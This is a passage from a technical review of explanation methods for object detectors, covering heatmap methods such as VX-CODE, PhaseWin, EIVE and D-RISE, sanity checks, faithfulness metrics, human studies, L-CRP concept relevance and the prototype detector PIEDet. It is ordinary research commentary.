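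Adding one patch at a time can still miss a combination. Suppose a wheel and a roof each give 0 alone but 0.8 together, while a headlamp alone gives 0.2. A search for single patches starts with the headlamp because it can't detect the larger combined effect of the wheel and roof, which a search for pairs would pick first. Trying all pairs took 768 seconds per detection. Yamauchi and colleagues reduced this to 96 seconds, with almost no change in the scores, by pairing only the 30 most promising patches and returning to single patches after the first tenth of the image.

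For DETR on COCO, VX-CODE's insertion score with single patches is 0.904, compared with 0.871 for the best competitor and 0.839 for D-RISE. Its deletion score is 0.053, less than half that of any competitor. VX-CODE does better partly because it chooses each patch to raise the same similarity that the insertion score measures, and because it runs a separate search for deletion, while the other methods use one heatmap for both. Even so, a gradient method did better on insertion for Faster R-CNN on the PASCAL VOC dataset.

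In the same comparison, ODAM's insertion score on DETR was 0.659, well below D-RISE's, although Zhao and Chan had found ODAM ahead on FCOS. A ranking of heatmap methods on one detector may not hold for another.

Yamauchi and colleagues also planted a shortcut by placing a square marker just outside the top right corner of the object's box in 70% of their training images. For one aeroplane, VX-CODE highlighted both the aeroplane and the marker, while D-RISE highlighted only the marker. When an ordinary detector labelled a dog as a bird, they traced the mistake to the sky around the dog, and suggest that most training images of birds contain sky. Putting the same dog in front of a hedge would directly test whether the sky caused the mistake.

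### Searching with fewer runs: PhaseWin

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of regions that is enough to restore a detection. Each region should be both sufficient, meaning the score is high when only that region is kept, and necessary, meaning the score is low when it is removed. To measure both, the method adds the score with only the chosen regions to 1 minus the score without them. With the similarities above, the vehicle gets 0.5 + (1 − 0.1) = 1.4, the road 0.1 + (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and the sky 0 + (1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

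The usual greedy search tests every remaining region at each step. With 50 regions, it makes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 tests. Each test runs the detector twice, for a total of 2,550 runs. PhaseWin tests all regions once and accepts the best. It discards regions whose gain was far smaller than the best region's, sets middling ones aside for the next round, and retests only a few of the most promising. When the gains from these few become too small, it starts a new round.

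On COCO images with Grounding DINO, PhaseWin needed 537 runs per detection on average, compared with 2,549 for greedy search and 5,000 for D-RISE. Its insertion score was 0.479, between 0.520 for greedy search and 0.441 for D-RISE. Gu and colleagues write that PhaseWin beats every method except greedy search on the standard scores, but D-RISE had a slightly better deletion score on these images, 0.040 against 0.042.

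PhaseWin also provably comes close to greedy search under certain assumptions, one of which is that adding a region never lowers the combined score. That assumption may fail in the cases engineers most want to understand. For example, if the sky makes the detector mistake a dog for a bird, adding the sky lowers the score for "dog".

### Attention inside a DETR: EIVE

*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) builds heatmaps from the cross-attention weights that a DETR already computes, so it needs neither masks nor gradients. Each query collects information from the encoded image by giving every position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. EIVE finds the query whose final box and class best match the object, follows it back through all six decoder layers and combines its weights into one heatmap.

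EIVE takes 0.044 seconds per object on the original DETR, compared with 18 seconds for D-RISE with 2,000 masks. Its insertion score for the class is 0.229, while ODAM and D-RISE both score about 0.177. On Deformable DETR, EIVE scores 0.387 and D-RISE scores 0.270. EIVE has the best insertion scores on most of the five detectors tested, but its deletion scores are often no better than those of D-RISE. It works only on detectors of the DETR family.

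For someone studying context, EIVE has a serious drawback, because its heatmap may barely show background that has a high weight in only one layer. EIVE combines the layers with both an arithmetic and a geometric mean, then takes the square root of their product. Suppose two layers are equally important. A cell on the vehicle has a weight of 0.4 in both, and a cell on the road has 0.4 in one and 0.001 in the other. The vehicle cell's heat is 0.4. The road cell's means are about 0.2 and 0.02, so its heat is only about 0.06, even though its weight in one layer equals the vehicle's. Xiang and colleagues intend this, because they want to suppress scattered responses to the background.

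A high attention weight also does not prove that a position mattered, because the information there may have little effect on the output. The detector may have used information about the road even if the road has a low weight. A DETR's encoder mixes information from the whole image before the queries attend to it, so the cell on the vehicle may already contain information about the road.

The next table lists the reported costs.

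| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | outputs | 70 s per image for YOLOv3, 170 s for Faster R-CNN |
| ODAM | gradients and feature maps | 0.002 s per detection for FCOS |
| VX-CODE, pairs of patches | outputs | 96 s per detection for DETR |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | outputs | 537 runs per detection for Grounding DINO |
| EIVE | attention weights of a DETR | 0.044 s per detection for DETR |

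These figures come from different graphics cards and detectors. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.17 seconds for ODAM on DETR, about 85 times Zhao and Chan's figure for FCOS. D-RISE also uses the same 5,000 runs to explain every detection in an image. For a street scene with 20 detections, D-RISE would take 70 seconds on YOLOv3, while VX-CODE, at 96 seconds per detection, would take 32 minutes on DETR.

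### Masked images look like nothing in training

A D-RISE mask blacks out about half the photograph. In a 1,280 by 640 pixel image, each grid cell covers 80 by 40 pixels, so a car 240 pixels wide and 120 high covers at least nine cells. A mask has a 1 in 512 chance of keeping all nine, so about 10 of the 5,000 masks do. In nearly all the others, the detector receives a car with dark patches on it, unlike anything in its training photographs.

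The similarity may fall because the detector has lost useful evidence or because the altered image is unlike any it was trained on. Suppose blacking out the road lowers the similarity from 0.9 to 0.5, but replacing the road with grass lowers it only to 0.8. Most of the first drop would then come from the black area rather than the loss of the road.

A mask can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. They enlarge their masks smoothly to avoid sharp edges, and when they compute insertion scores, they blur hidden regions instead of blacking them out. But blurring can leave evidence in the image, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

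Random masks partly cancel the general effect of black patches, because a tester compares masks that keep the road with masks that hide it, and both black out about half the image. The effect does not cancel for patches next to the object, such as on the road under a car, where a dark edge can hide the object's outline.

A tester could fill the holes with realistic scenery, as Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did when they replaced seals with ice or water. But a program that fills holes plausibly will usually replace a missing piece of road with more road, so the detector loses no information. No filling is neutral, because black, blur and grass each test something different. A tester who wants to know how the detector handles cars that have left the road should fill the hole with a field.

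### One heatmap explains one detection

Even with a perfect heatmap for one car on a road, an engineer cannot tell whether the detector will find another car in a field. Hiding the road shows how the first car's detection depends on it. Detecting another car may depend less on the road if that car is larger, better lit or less obscured.

Average heatmaps cover more images, but they can hide important differences between them. Suppose the road accounts for half the heat in 10 images out of 100 and for none in the other 90. Its average share is 5%, the same as if it accounted for 5% of the heat in every image. To look for groups of images in which one feature matters a great deal, Petsiuk and colleagues also clustered their COCO heatmaps. This method had earlier revealed a classifier that relied on a watermark, but they found only groups such as animals facing left and animals facing right.

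Their averages also include only objects that the detector found, so a car it misses doesn't contribute to the average for "car". Aligning the heatmaps by box favours context with a fixed position relative to the object, such as the tap above a sink. A building that may stand on either side of a fire engine blurs into the background.

Averaging is also slow. The YOLOv3 averages cover about 40,000 images, which at 70 seconds each takes 32 days on one graphics card. For Faster R-CNN, which is slower, the researchers used only 5,000 images and 2,000 masks. Averaging ODAM or EIVE heatmaps would be faster, but the results would have the weaknesses of gradients or attention weights.

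Heatmaps do not show the effect of conditions such as fog, darkness or a new camera angle. These conditions affect every part of the image, so a mask cannot remove them and leave the rest. A heatmap of a pedestrian in fog may show that the detector used the person's legs, but not whether the fog made the detector less confident.

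## Whether a heatmap depends on the detector it explains

A program that only marks sharp changes in brightness would highlight a car's outline without using a detector at all, so a heatmap that highlights the same outline is not enough to show that the detector recognises cars by their shape. An engineer can test whether the heatmap depends on the detector by erasing what the detector has learned and making the heatmap again. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot show what the detector had learned.

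### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests for classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heatmap for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

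The two toy detectors from the first section, one relying on shape and the other on the road, show why a heatmap should depend on the detector's weights. The gradient of the sum is the pair of weights, so a gradient heatmap marks the shape for the first detector and the road for the second. If a method gave both detectors the same heatmap, an engineer could not use it to tell which one will miss a car in a field.

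An edge detector is such a method. In its simplest form, it subtracts each pixel's brightness from its neighbour's. A row with brightness 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 gives 0, 0, 190, 0, so the output is large only where the dark road meets the white car. The result looks like a plausible explanation because objects have outlines and people expect an object detector to use them. But the calculation doesn't use the object detector's weights or training labels, so randomising either leaves the picture the same.

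Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method with crisp heatmaps, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the signs, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, no longer matched the original, a change that someone judging by eye could easily have missed.

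### Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient of an output with respect to each pixel, but sets negative values to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU. If brightening a pixel raises the output by 2 through one unit and lowers it by 3 through another, the ordinary gradient is −1, but Guided Backpropagation drops the negative path and gives 2.

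Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, usually black, and changes it in small steps into the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. Averaging helps when a score has levelled off. If a score rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, but the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the method assigns x a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The multiplication also explains why the bird appears in the heatmap, because it reproduces the image's own pattern even when the gradients are random.

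SmoothGrad makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, makes a heatmap for each copy and averages the heatmaps. It works with any of the other methods and usually reduces speckles.

### Twelve combinations of detector and method

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors trained on COCO: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage SSD, and the newer, also one-stage, EfficientDet-D0. They made separate heatmaps for the class and for each of the box's four coordinates.

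For the weight test, they inspected heatmaps for 15 randomly chosen detections and scored each combination on six criteria. A combination gained a point if the fully randomised detector's heatmap

- did not look like the output of an edge detector,
- did not highlight only the object in question,
- highlighted more than one object,
- had a different texture from the original,
- had no artefacts such as a checkerboard pattern, and
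- had a different range of values.

It lost a point for each criterion it did not meet and gained a bonus point if it met at least one, so the highest possible score is 7.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Smoothed | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

SSD lost points because its heatmaps resembled edges when its weights were randomised. Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that persisted as its weights became random. With Guided Backpropagation, it also failed the criteria on texture and on highlighting several objects. The published examples for box coordinates use smoothed Guided Backpropagation, and Faster R-CNN fails on those too.

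The paper gives conflicting accounts of which combinations passed. Under its scoring rule, meeting any one criterion counts as a pass, so all twelve pass. According to the discussion of the results, all the methods also pass, because the heatmaps changed in texture, in the pixels they highlighted and in a measure of similarity. But according to the figure captions, Faster R-CNN fails, and according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The scoring rule is too lenient to settle the matter, because two identical pictures could count as a pass. Random weights nearly always change the range of a gradient heatmap, but the software rescales every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before anyone sees it.

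The researchers ran the label test only on SSD, so it does not support the conclusion about EfficientDet-D0 either. They trained one SSD on correctly labelled sonar images of marine debris and another on random classes and noisy boxes. All the methods they tried gave different heatmaps for the two detectors. For some objects the heatmaps differed only in intensity and texture, so the researchers recommend testing each class separately.

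Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the explanation method. The average scores support this, ranging from 3 to 7 across detectors but only from 4.3 to 5.7 across methods. However, the same method can work differently on different detectors. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to set to zero and becomes the plain gradient, which had already passed the test on classifiers. The same would happen in YOLOv8n, which uses SiLU. Integrated Gradients allows a fairer comparison, and its scores of 7, 5 and 5 differ by a single criterion. The result is good evidence that a test on one detector does not carry over to another, but weak evidence that newer detectors are easier to explain.

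### Does the task confound the test?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that two heatmaps can be alike because of the images rather than the method. Adebayo and colleagues ran some of their tests on images that contain only a handwritten digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too. If it does, similar heatmaps would be correct for both networks. Many ImageNet photographs also show one centred object.

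In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both the trained network and the images. They propose to average the effect of training over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x).

Here S is the heatmap for image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. If Λ is not zero, the method depends on the network.

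They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one from the first group of classes, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed these tests.

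So Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights, and a failed test does not prove that it never does. But an engineer usually has one detector and one task. If the heatmaps for that task look the same with random weights, they cannot show what training added, even if they are correct. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap for debugging has to depend on the model. They question whether passing the test means much, since both methods pass when the tasks are suitable.

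Detector images usually contain several objects, which weakens this confounder, but detectors introduce another because the tester chooses which box to explain. Even in a random detector, the class score for a box on car A comes mostly from the part of the feature map around car A, so the heatmap may fall there without any training. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that fits this. As an SSD trained on sonar images, its heatmaps for a chain went from scattered to concentrated on the chain, while those for a small hook changed less.

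### Noise can pass

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different objection. These tests often compare heatmaps by structural similarity (SSIM), which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmaps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical patches give 1, while two unrelated patches of noise give 0.01/2.01 = 0.005. A program that ignored the detector and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get almost the best possible result.

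The objection applies to EfficientDet-D0, whose Guided Backpropagation heatmaps were noisy even before randomisation. Some of its high score may come from noise.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good heatmap should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot either, so the heatmap should still give the grass a low score. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, they found that randomising one layer left the outputs similar to the originals. They found that Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the change in output, although it does worse under randomisation.

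Recent papers still use the weight test, usually as one check among several. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), passing is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP's heatmaps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of a classifier were randomised. The heatmaps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) look like edges, but the regions selected before and after full randomisation overlapped with an average IoU of only 0.04. For detectors, Yamauchi and colleagues show an example in which the patches chosen by VX-CODE change when DETR's weights are randomised.

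### Insertion, deletion and pointing scores

Randomisation tests whether a heatmap depends on the detector at all. The insertion and deletion scores from the previous section are meant to measure how well the heatmap ranks the regions the detector uses. In one example, an image has four equal regions, and a heatmap gives the front of a car a heat of 4, its rear 3, the road 2 and the sky 1. The table shows the detector's confidence as the tester removes or restores the regions, hottest first.

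| Regions changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence, insertion | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each score is the area under the line through these points, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. The deletion score is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) = 0.26, and the insertion score is 0.25 × (0 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.45) = 0.61. Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, which gives 0.35 here.

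The pointing score is the share of heatmaps whose hottest point lies inside the labelled object. In this example the hottest region is the front of the car, so the heatmap counts as a hit. An energy-based version measures the share of the heat inside the box, which here is (4 + 3)/10 = 70%.

Judging heatmaps by pointing scores assumes that the detector uses the object. For the toy detector that relies on the road, a correct heatmap would mark the road and score zero. A program that coloured in the detector's box would score close to 100% whenever the box was right. Pointing scores are therefore a poor guide for finding shortcuts outside the object.

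### ODExAI: faithfulness, position and cost

*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) uses these scores to compare D-RISE, D-CLOSE and G-CAME on Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector YOLOX. D-CLOSE hides parts of the image as D-RISE does, but first divides it into segments of several sizes. G-CAME multiplies feature maps by gradients, then uses a bell-shaped weighting to concentrate the result around the object. The table gives the results on COCO.

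| Detector | Method | Insertion minus deletion | Hottest point in object | Heat in box | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | D-CLOSE | 0.881 | 88% | 35% | 70 |
| YOLOX | D-RISE | 0.769 | 87% | 18% | 99 |
| YOLOX | G-CAME | 0.644 | 94% | 67% | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | D-CLOSE | 0.863 | 88% | 36% | 71 |
| Faster R-CNN | D-RISE | 0.715 | 84% | 21% | 99 |
| Faster R-CNN | G-CAME | 0.549 | 96% | 70% | 0.5 |

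D-CLOSE scores best on insertion and deletion, while G-CAME produces the best-localized heatmaps and is more than 100 times as fast. The ranking is the same on PASCAL VOC, but with YOLOX, D-CLOSE's lead over D-RISE narrows to 0.676 versus 0.672.

Nguyen and colleagues overstate the first result when they take it to mean that D-CLOSE is closely aligned with the detector's true decision process. D-CLOSE measures what happens when it hides regions, and so do insertion and deletion. G-CAME's weighting pulls heat towards the object, which raises its pointing scores. Each method may do well partly because its score resembles the way it works.

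*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) compared heatmaps for YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN with maps of where people attended while doing the same task. The human maps scored higher on faithfulness than the heatmaps, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked. The researchers suggest that the detectors use similar information to people. But a human attention map would stay the same if someone randomised the detector's weights, so a picture can fail the randomisation test completely and still score well on faithfulness.

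### What people prefer

*DExT* used the same three detectors and four methods as the later randomisation study. It calculated insertion and deletion scores and also asked 52 people, including engineers, students and office secretaries, to compare pairs of heatmaps. It treated each comparison as a game between two methods and calculated Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players.

People preferred smoothed Guided Backpropagation for SSD and EfficientDet-D0, and smoothed Integrated Gradients for Faster R-CNN. Each person made seven comparisons, for a total of 364, or about 20 for each pair of methods on each detector. If 13 out of 20 people preferred one method, chance could easily explain it (p = 0.26). The researchers acknowledge that the heatmap people prefer need not match what the detector used. This is a real concern for Guided Backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues found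 that its crisp pictures can persist in a network that has learned nothing.

The tests also rank heatmaps differently. All four methods explained SSD best on insertion and deletion, but EfficientDet-D0 did best in the randomisation study. For Faster R-CNN, the two forms of Guided Backpropagation ranked first and second on insertion and deletion, but had the lowest randomisation scores of all twelve combinations of method and detector. Binder and colleagues had found the same conflict between tests in classifiers.

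### Predicting the next failure

A heatmap that passes the randomisation test depends on the model. Engineers need more than that, because they look at heatmaps to predict what the detector will do on the next image. Researchers can measure directly whether heatmaps help with this by showing people some heatmaps and then asking them to predict the detector's output for new images.

Most such studies concern classifiers, and their results are mixed. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps predicted a classifier's output significantly more accurately, but the benefit was limited. Their predictions were most accurate (79.4%) when the classifier had correctly recognised an object, and heatmaps for objects it had missed were of almost no use. A heatmap can mark only the evidence that is present for a class, which seriously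 limits its use to anyone who wants to know when a detector will miss a pedestrian.

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) describes one study in which heatmaps helped people predict which of two similar types of leaf an AI would choose. In another, whether heatmaps helped or harmed depended on the AI's accuracy. In a third, some participants could not tell from heatmaps whether a classifier relied on the picture or on a caption within it, although heatmaps are supposed to reveal such shortcuts.

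Comparable studies of detectors are hard to find. The closest recent one is *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026), which uses an augmented-reality headset to project heatmaps from YOLOv8 and YOLOv12 onto real objects about four times a second. In one example, a user looking for a can of beans in a fridge also sees heat on a similar can of pet food. The user can easily test a guess on the spot by covering or moving either can and watching the heatmap and the detection change. Participants with a background in AI clearly preferred the headset to conventional tools, although it demanded more mental effort. These findings do not show how accurately people predicted the detector's mistakes.

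Two studies outside detection offer a design that would measure this. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants study images with explanations and the model's predictions, then predict the model's output from new images alone, while a control group never sees the explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses charts of measurements over time and varies the heatmap's overlap with the true evidence from 100% down to 55%. Researchers who had planted a shortcut in a detector could vary the heatmap's correctness in the same way.

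A study of detectors would also need test images with equal numbers of found and missed pedestrians. If the detector finds 90% of pedestrians, a participant who always answers "found" is right 90% of the time without looking at a heatmap. With equal numbers, the same participant would score 50%, and any advantage the heatmap group had over the control group would show how much the heatmaps helped.

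## Tracing a detection to concepts inside the network

A heatmap may mark the water around a surfboard, but it does not show whether the detector responded to the spray, the colour or a person in the water. One feature map, or channel, in the detector may respond mostly to spray and another mostly to people. An engineer who knew which channels contributed to a detection could tell more about what the detector found in the marked region.

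*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) introduces L-CRP, a method for tracing a detection to concepts inside the network. It gives each channel a share of the detection and measures how much of that share comes from outside the object's box.

### Dividing a score among neurons

L-CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes one output of the network and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, and so on down to the pixels. The rule for each step is

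R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributes to neuron j (its value times the weight between them), zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j, and Rⱼ is the relevance that j has already received. Neuron i's relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from neurons in the layer above. The fractions for each neuron j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

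Suppose a network has two inputs, vehicle = 2 and road = 1, and three neurons. Neuron A computes 2 × vehicle + road = 5, neuron B computes vehicle + 3 × road = 5, and the output neuron adds A and B to get 10. LRP gives A and B a relevance of 5 each, then divides each neuron's relevance between the two inputs.

| | Vehicle | Road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Through B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
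| Both | 6 | 4 | 10 |

An ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) heatmap shows relevance only at the input pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), which also shows how channels in the intermediate layers contribute. CRP blocks the relevance of every channel in a layer except one and propagates the rest back to the input, which produces a heatmap for that channel alone. The channel's share of the output is the sum of its relevance over all positions.

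L-CRP applies this to detectors by starting from the class score of one box and setting every other output to zero. Each box therefore gets its own explanation, which takes seconds to compute, while random masking takes minutes. The explanation covers the choice of class but not the position of the box.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute +10 and −9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 10 and −9. One variant, LRP-z⁺, uses only the positive contributions, so the same two neurons receive relevances of 1 and 0. It gives smoother heatmaps but discards negative evidence, much as Guided Backpropagation does.

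Dreyer and colleagues tested the channel shares on 100 detections by setting the most relevant channels to zero one after another and measuring how far the class score fell. On their summary measure, where a larger number means a steeper fall, the best LRP variant scored 2.39 for YOLOv5 and 1.45 for YOLOv6. Choosing the most active channels instead scored at best 1.46 and 1.00. Activity is a poor guide to which channels a detection used, because a channel can be very active due to another object in the photograph.

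### The context score

A channel's context score is the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object's box, averaged over images. In the toy network, neuron B scores 3/5 = 0.6 and neuron A scores 1/5 = 0.2. If only 1 of B's 4 units of relevance fell on the road in a second image, B's score would be (0.6 + 0.25)/2 = 0.425.

The score depends on how people drew the boxes. Grass visible between a giraffe's legs counts as part of the giraffe, while the tap above a sink counts as context.

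Dreyer and colleagues first show how a segmentation network processes a photograph of a horse, its rider and a hurdle. One channel that helped the network mark the horse had its relevance on the hurdle, and they call this channel "vertical bar". They found similar channels in the object detector YOLOv6, where several channels that contributed to detecting people responded to things that often appear with people, such as kites, horses and surfboards in splashing water.

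They compute the score separately for each class because the same channel can play different roles for different classes. One YOLOv6 channel responds to a wavy texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. This texture is part of the object for birds but part of the surroundings for boats.

### Changing the background and switching channels off

To check the scores, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of 60 randomly chosen detections with grey, a random colour or one of two kinds of noise, each at full and half strength. They measured how much each channel's relevance changed. If a channel's relevance fell from 5 to 2, for example, its background sensitivity was 3/5 = 0.6. Channels with high context scores should be the most sensitive.

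The correlation between L-CRP's context scores and sensitivity was 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. Scores computed from activations had correlations of 0.71 and 0.66, so L-CRP ranked YOLOv6's channels only slightly better. Its advantage was clearer in the size of the scores, which typically differed from sensitivity by 0.17 for L-CRP and 0.40 for activations across the four networks in the study. In a photograph with several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin is active on all of them, so an activation-based score for one giraffe's detection counts the others as context.

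This is reasonable evidence that the context score measures where a channel gets its information. It is weaker evidence about detections, because the check compares relevance values with each other and does not test whether the detector still finds the object.

Other experiments did measure the output. In one photograph, channels that respond to dogs contributed to the detection of a frisbee. When the researchers removed the dog and filled in the gap, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. They also switched off the dog channels without changing the photographs. This lowered the class score for "frisbee", before its conversion into a confidence, by about 6% on photographs with a dog, but did not change it significantly on photographs without one.

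A fall of 6% would lower a confidence of 0.88 to 0.87, a small change that rarely decides whether a detector reports an object. The missed frisbee comes from a single photograph, and removing a dog also removes information that the chosen channels may not carry.

Switching off the "person" channels affected surfboard detection more than switching off the "surfboard" channels affected person detection. Dreyer and colleagues expected this, because 97% of the training images with a surfboard also show a person, but only 5% of those with a person show a surfboard. In four photographs, switching off three of the 512 channels in one layer made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. They selected these photographs as examples and do not report how often this happens. Still, an engineer could use the result to choose a specific test, such as whether the model detects surfboards without people nearby, in a shop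 or on the roof of a parked car.

### Putting names to channels

L-CRP computes a channel's relevance and context score without identifying what the channel responds to. To help people interpret a channel, CRP collects the images in which it was most relevant and crops them to the relevant region. A researcher then decides what the crops have in common and names the channel accordingly, for example "dog" or "vertical bar". Achtibat and colleagues say that the names they chose rest on their "subjective understanding" of these examples.

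An engineer who sees a dozen cropped images of splashing water might name a channel "water" when it actually responds to any bright, irregular texture. The engineer would then not expect it to respond to snow. The switching-off experiment gives the name "dog" some support, because the channels mattered only when a dog was present. But "animal" would also fit the result if the photographs without dogs contained no other animals.

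A channel may also have no single correct name. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that one neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns. A network may store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Dreyer and colleagues treat every channel as a separate concept, although they note that their method could also work with combinations.

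A further problem is that relevance is spread over many channels. Even with the LRP variant that concentrated relevance most for YOLOv6, about 18% of a layer's channels accounted for 80% of the relevance. In a layer of 512 channels, someone would have to name about 90 to cover that share. The two or three channels in a published figure are therefore a small part of the explanation.

### Few studies have looked for better units in detectors

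To try to separate features that share neurons, researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's values as a sum of features from a long list, with only a few active at a time. Suppose dogs produce the values (1, 0) in two channels, water produces (0, 1) and snow produces (0.7, 0.7), so each channel responds to two things. An autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time will represent (0.7, 0.7) as snow, because neither of the other features reproduces both numbers. This is usually right if most images contain few features, but a faint dog beside faint water could produce the same values.

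Most of this work concerns language models, and the work on vision has mainly covered networks that do not draw boxes. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studies an image classifier, and the "curve detectors" in its title are neurons that respond to curves. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies general-purpose vision transformers. It requires an explanation to be something people can test in controlled experiments and use to change the network's behaviour.

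Few such studies exist for detectors. *BlueGlass* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Grounding DINO, interpreted the features from images that activate them, and presented some representative examples. These show that some features have recognisable content, but they alone cannot establish that the detector uses those features. *Autoencoder based approach for the mitigation of spurious correlations* (2024) addressed a similar subject, but used an ordinary autoencoder with a YOLOv5 backbone to study false alarms in wheat fields. The autoencoder's reconstructed images highlighted patches of strong sunlight as well as wheat heads.

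Researchers also look for circuits, small sets of connected neurons that together carry out one step of a calculation. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues extracted circuits for particular concepts from vision models in 2024 and changed the models' predictions by editing those circuits. There seems to be no comparable study of a YOLO or DETR detector.

### PIEDet: prototypes inside the detector

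Instead of analysing a finished detector, Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, train one whose class scores also serve as its heatmap. PIEDet is a one-stage detector that learns a prototype for each class, which is a list of numbers representing typical features of that class. It has separate prototypes for small, medium and large scales, plus one for the background at each scale. At every position in the feature map, it computes

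class score = σ(features · prototype + constant),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. With features (3, 1), a "car" prototype (1, 0), a "dog" prototype (0, 1) and a constant of −2 for both, the scores are σ(1) = 0.73 for "car" and σ(−1) = 0.27 for "dog". To make the heatmap for "car", PIEDet enlarges the maps of "car" scores to the size of the image and averages them over the three scales.

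PIEDet's formula is similar to the last classification layer of an ordinary YOLOv8, which also multiplies the features at each position by one list of weights per class and adds a constant. PIEDet rescales these lists to a standard length, but it differs more in how it is trained. One added loss keeps the prototypes of different classes nearly perpendicular, so that features matching "car" do not also match "bus". Another rewards high responses inside labelled boxes and low ones outside.

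PIEDet was more accurate than YOLOv8 on all four datasets that the researchers used.

| Dataset | YOLOv8, mAP at IoU 0.5 | PIEDet |
|---|---|---|
| ExDark (photographs in low light) | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| RTTS (real haze) | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| VOC2012-FOG (artificial haze) | 58.9 | 63.7 |
| VOC2012 (normal light) | 62.3 | 66.3 |

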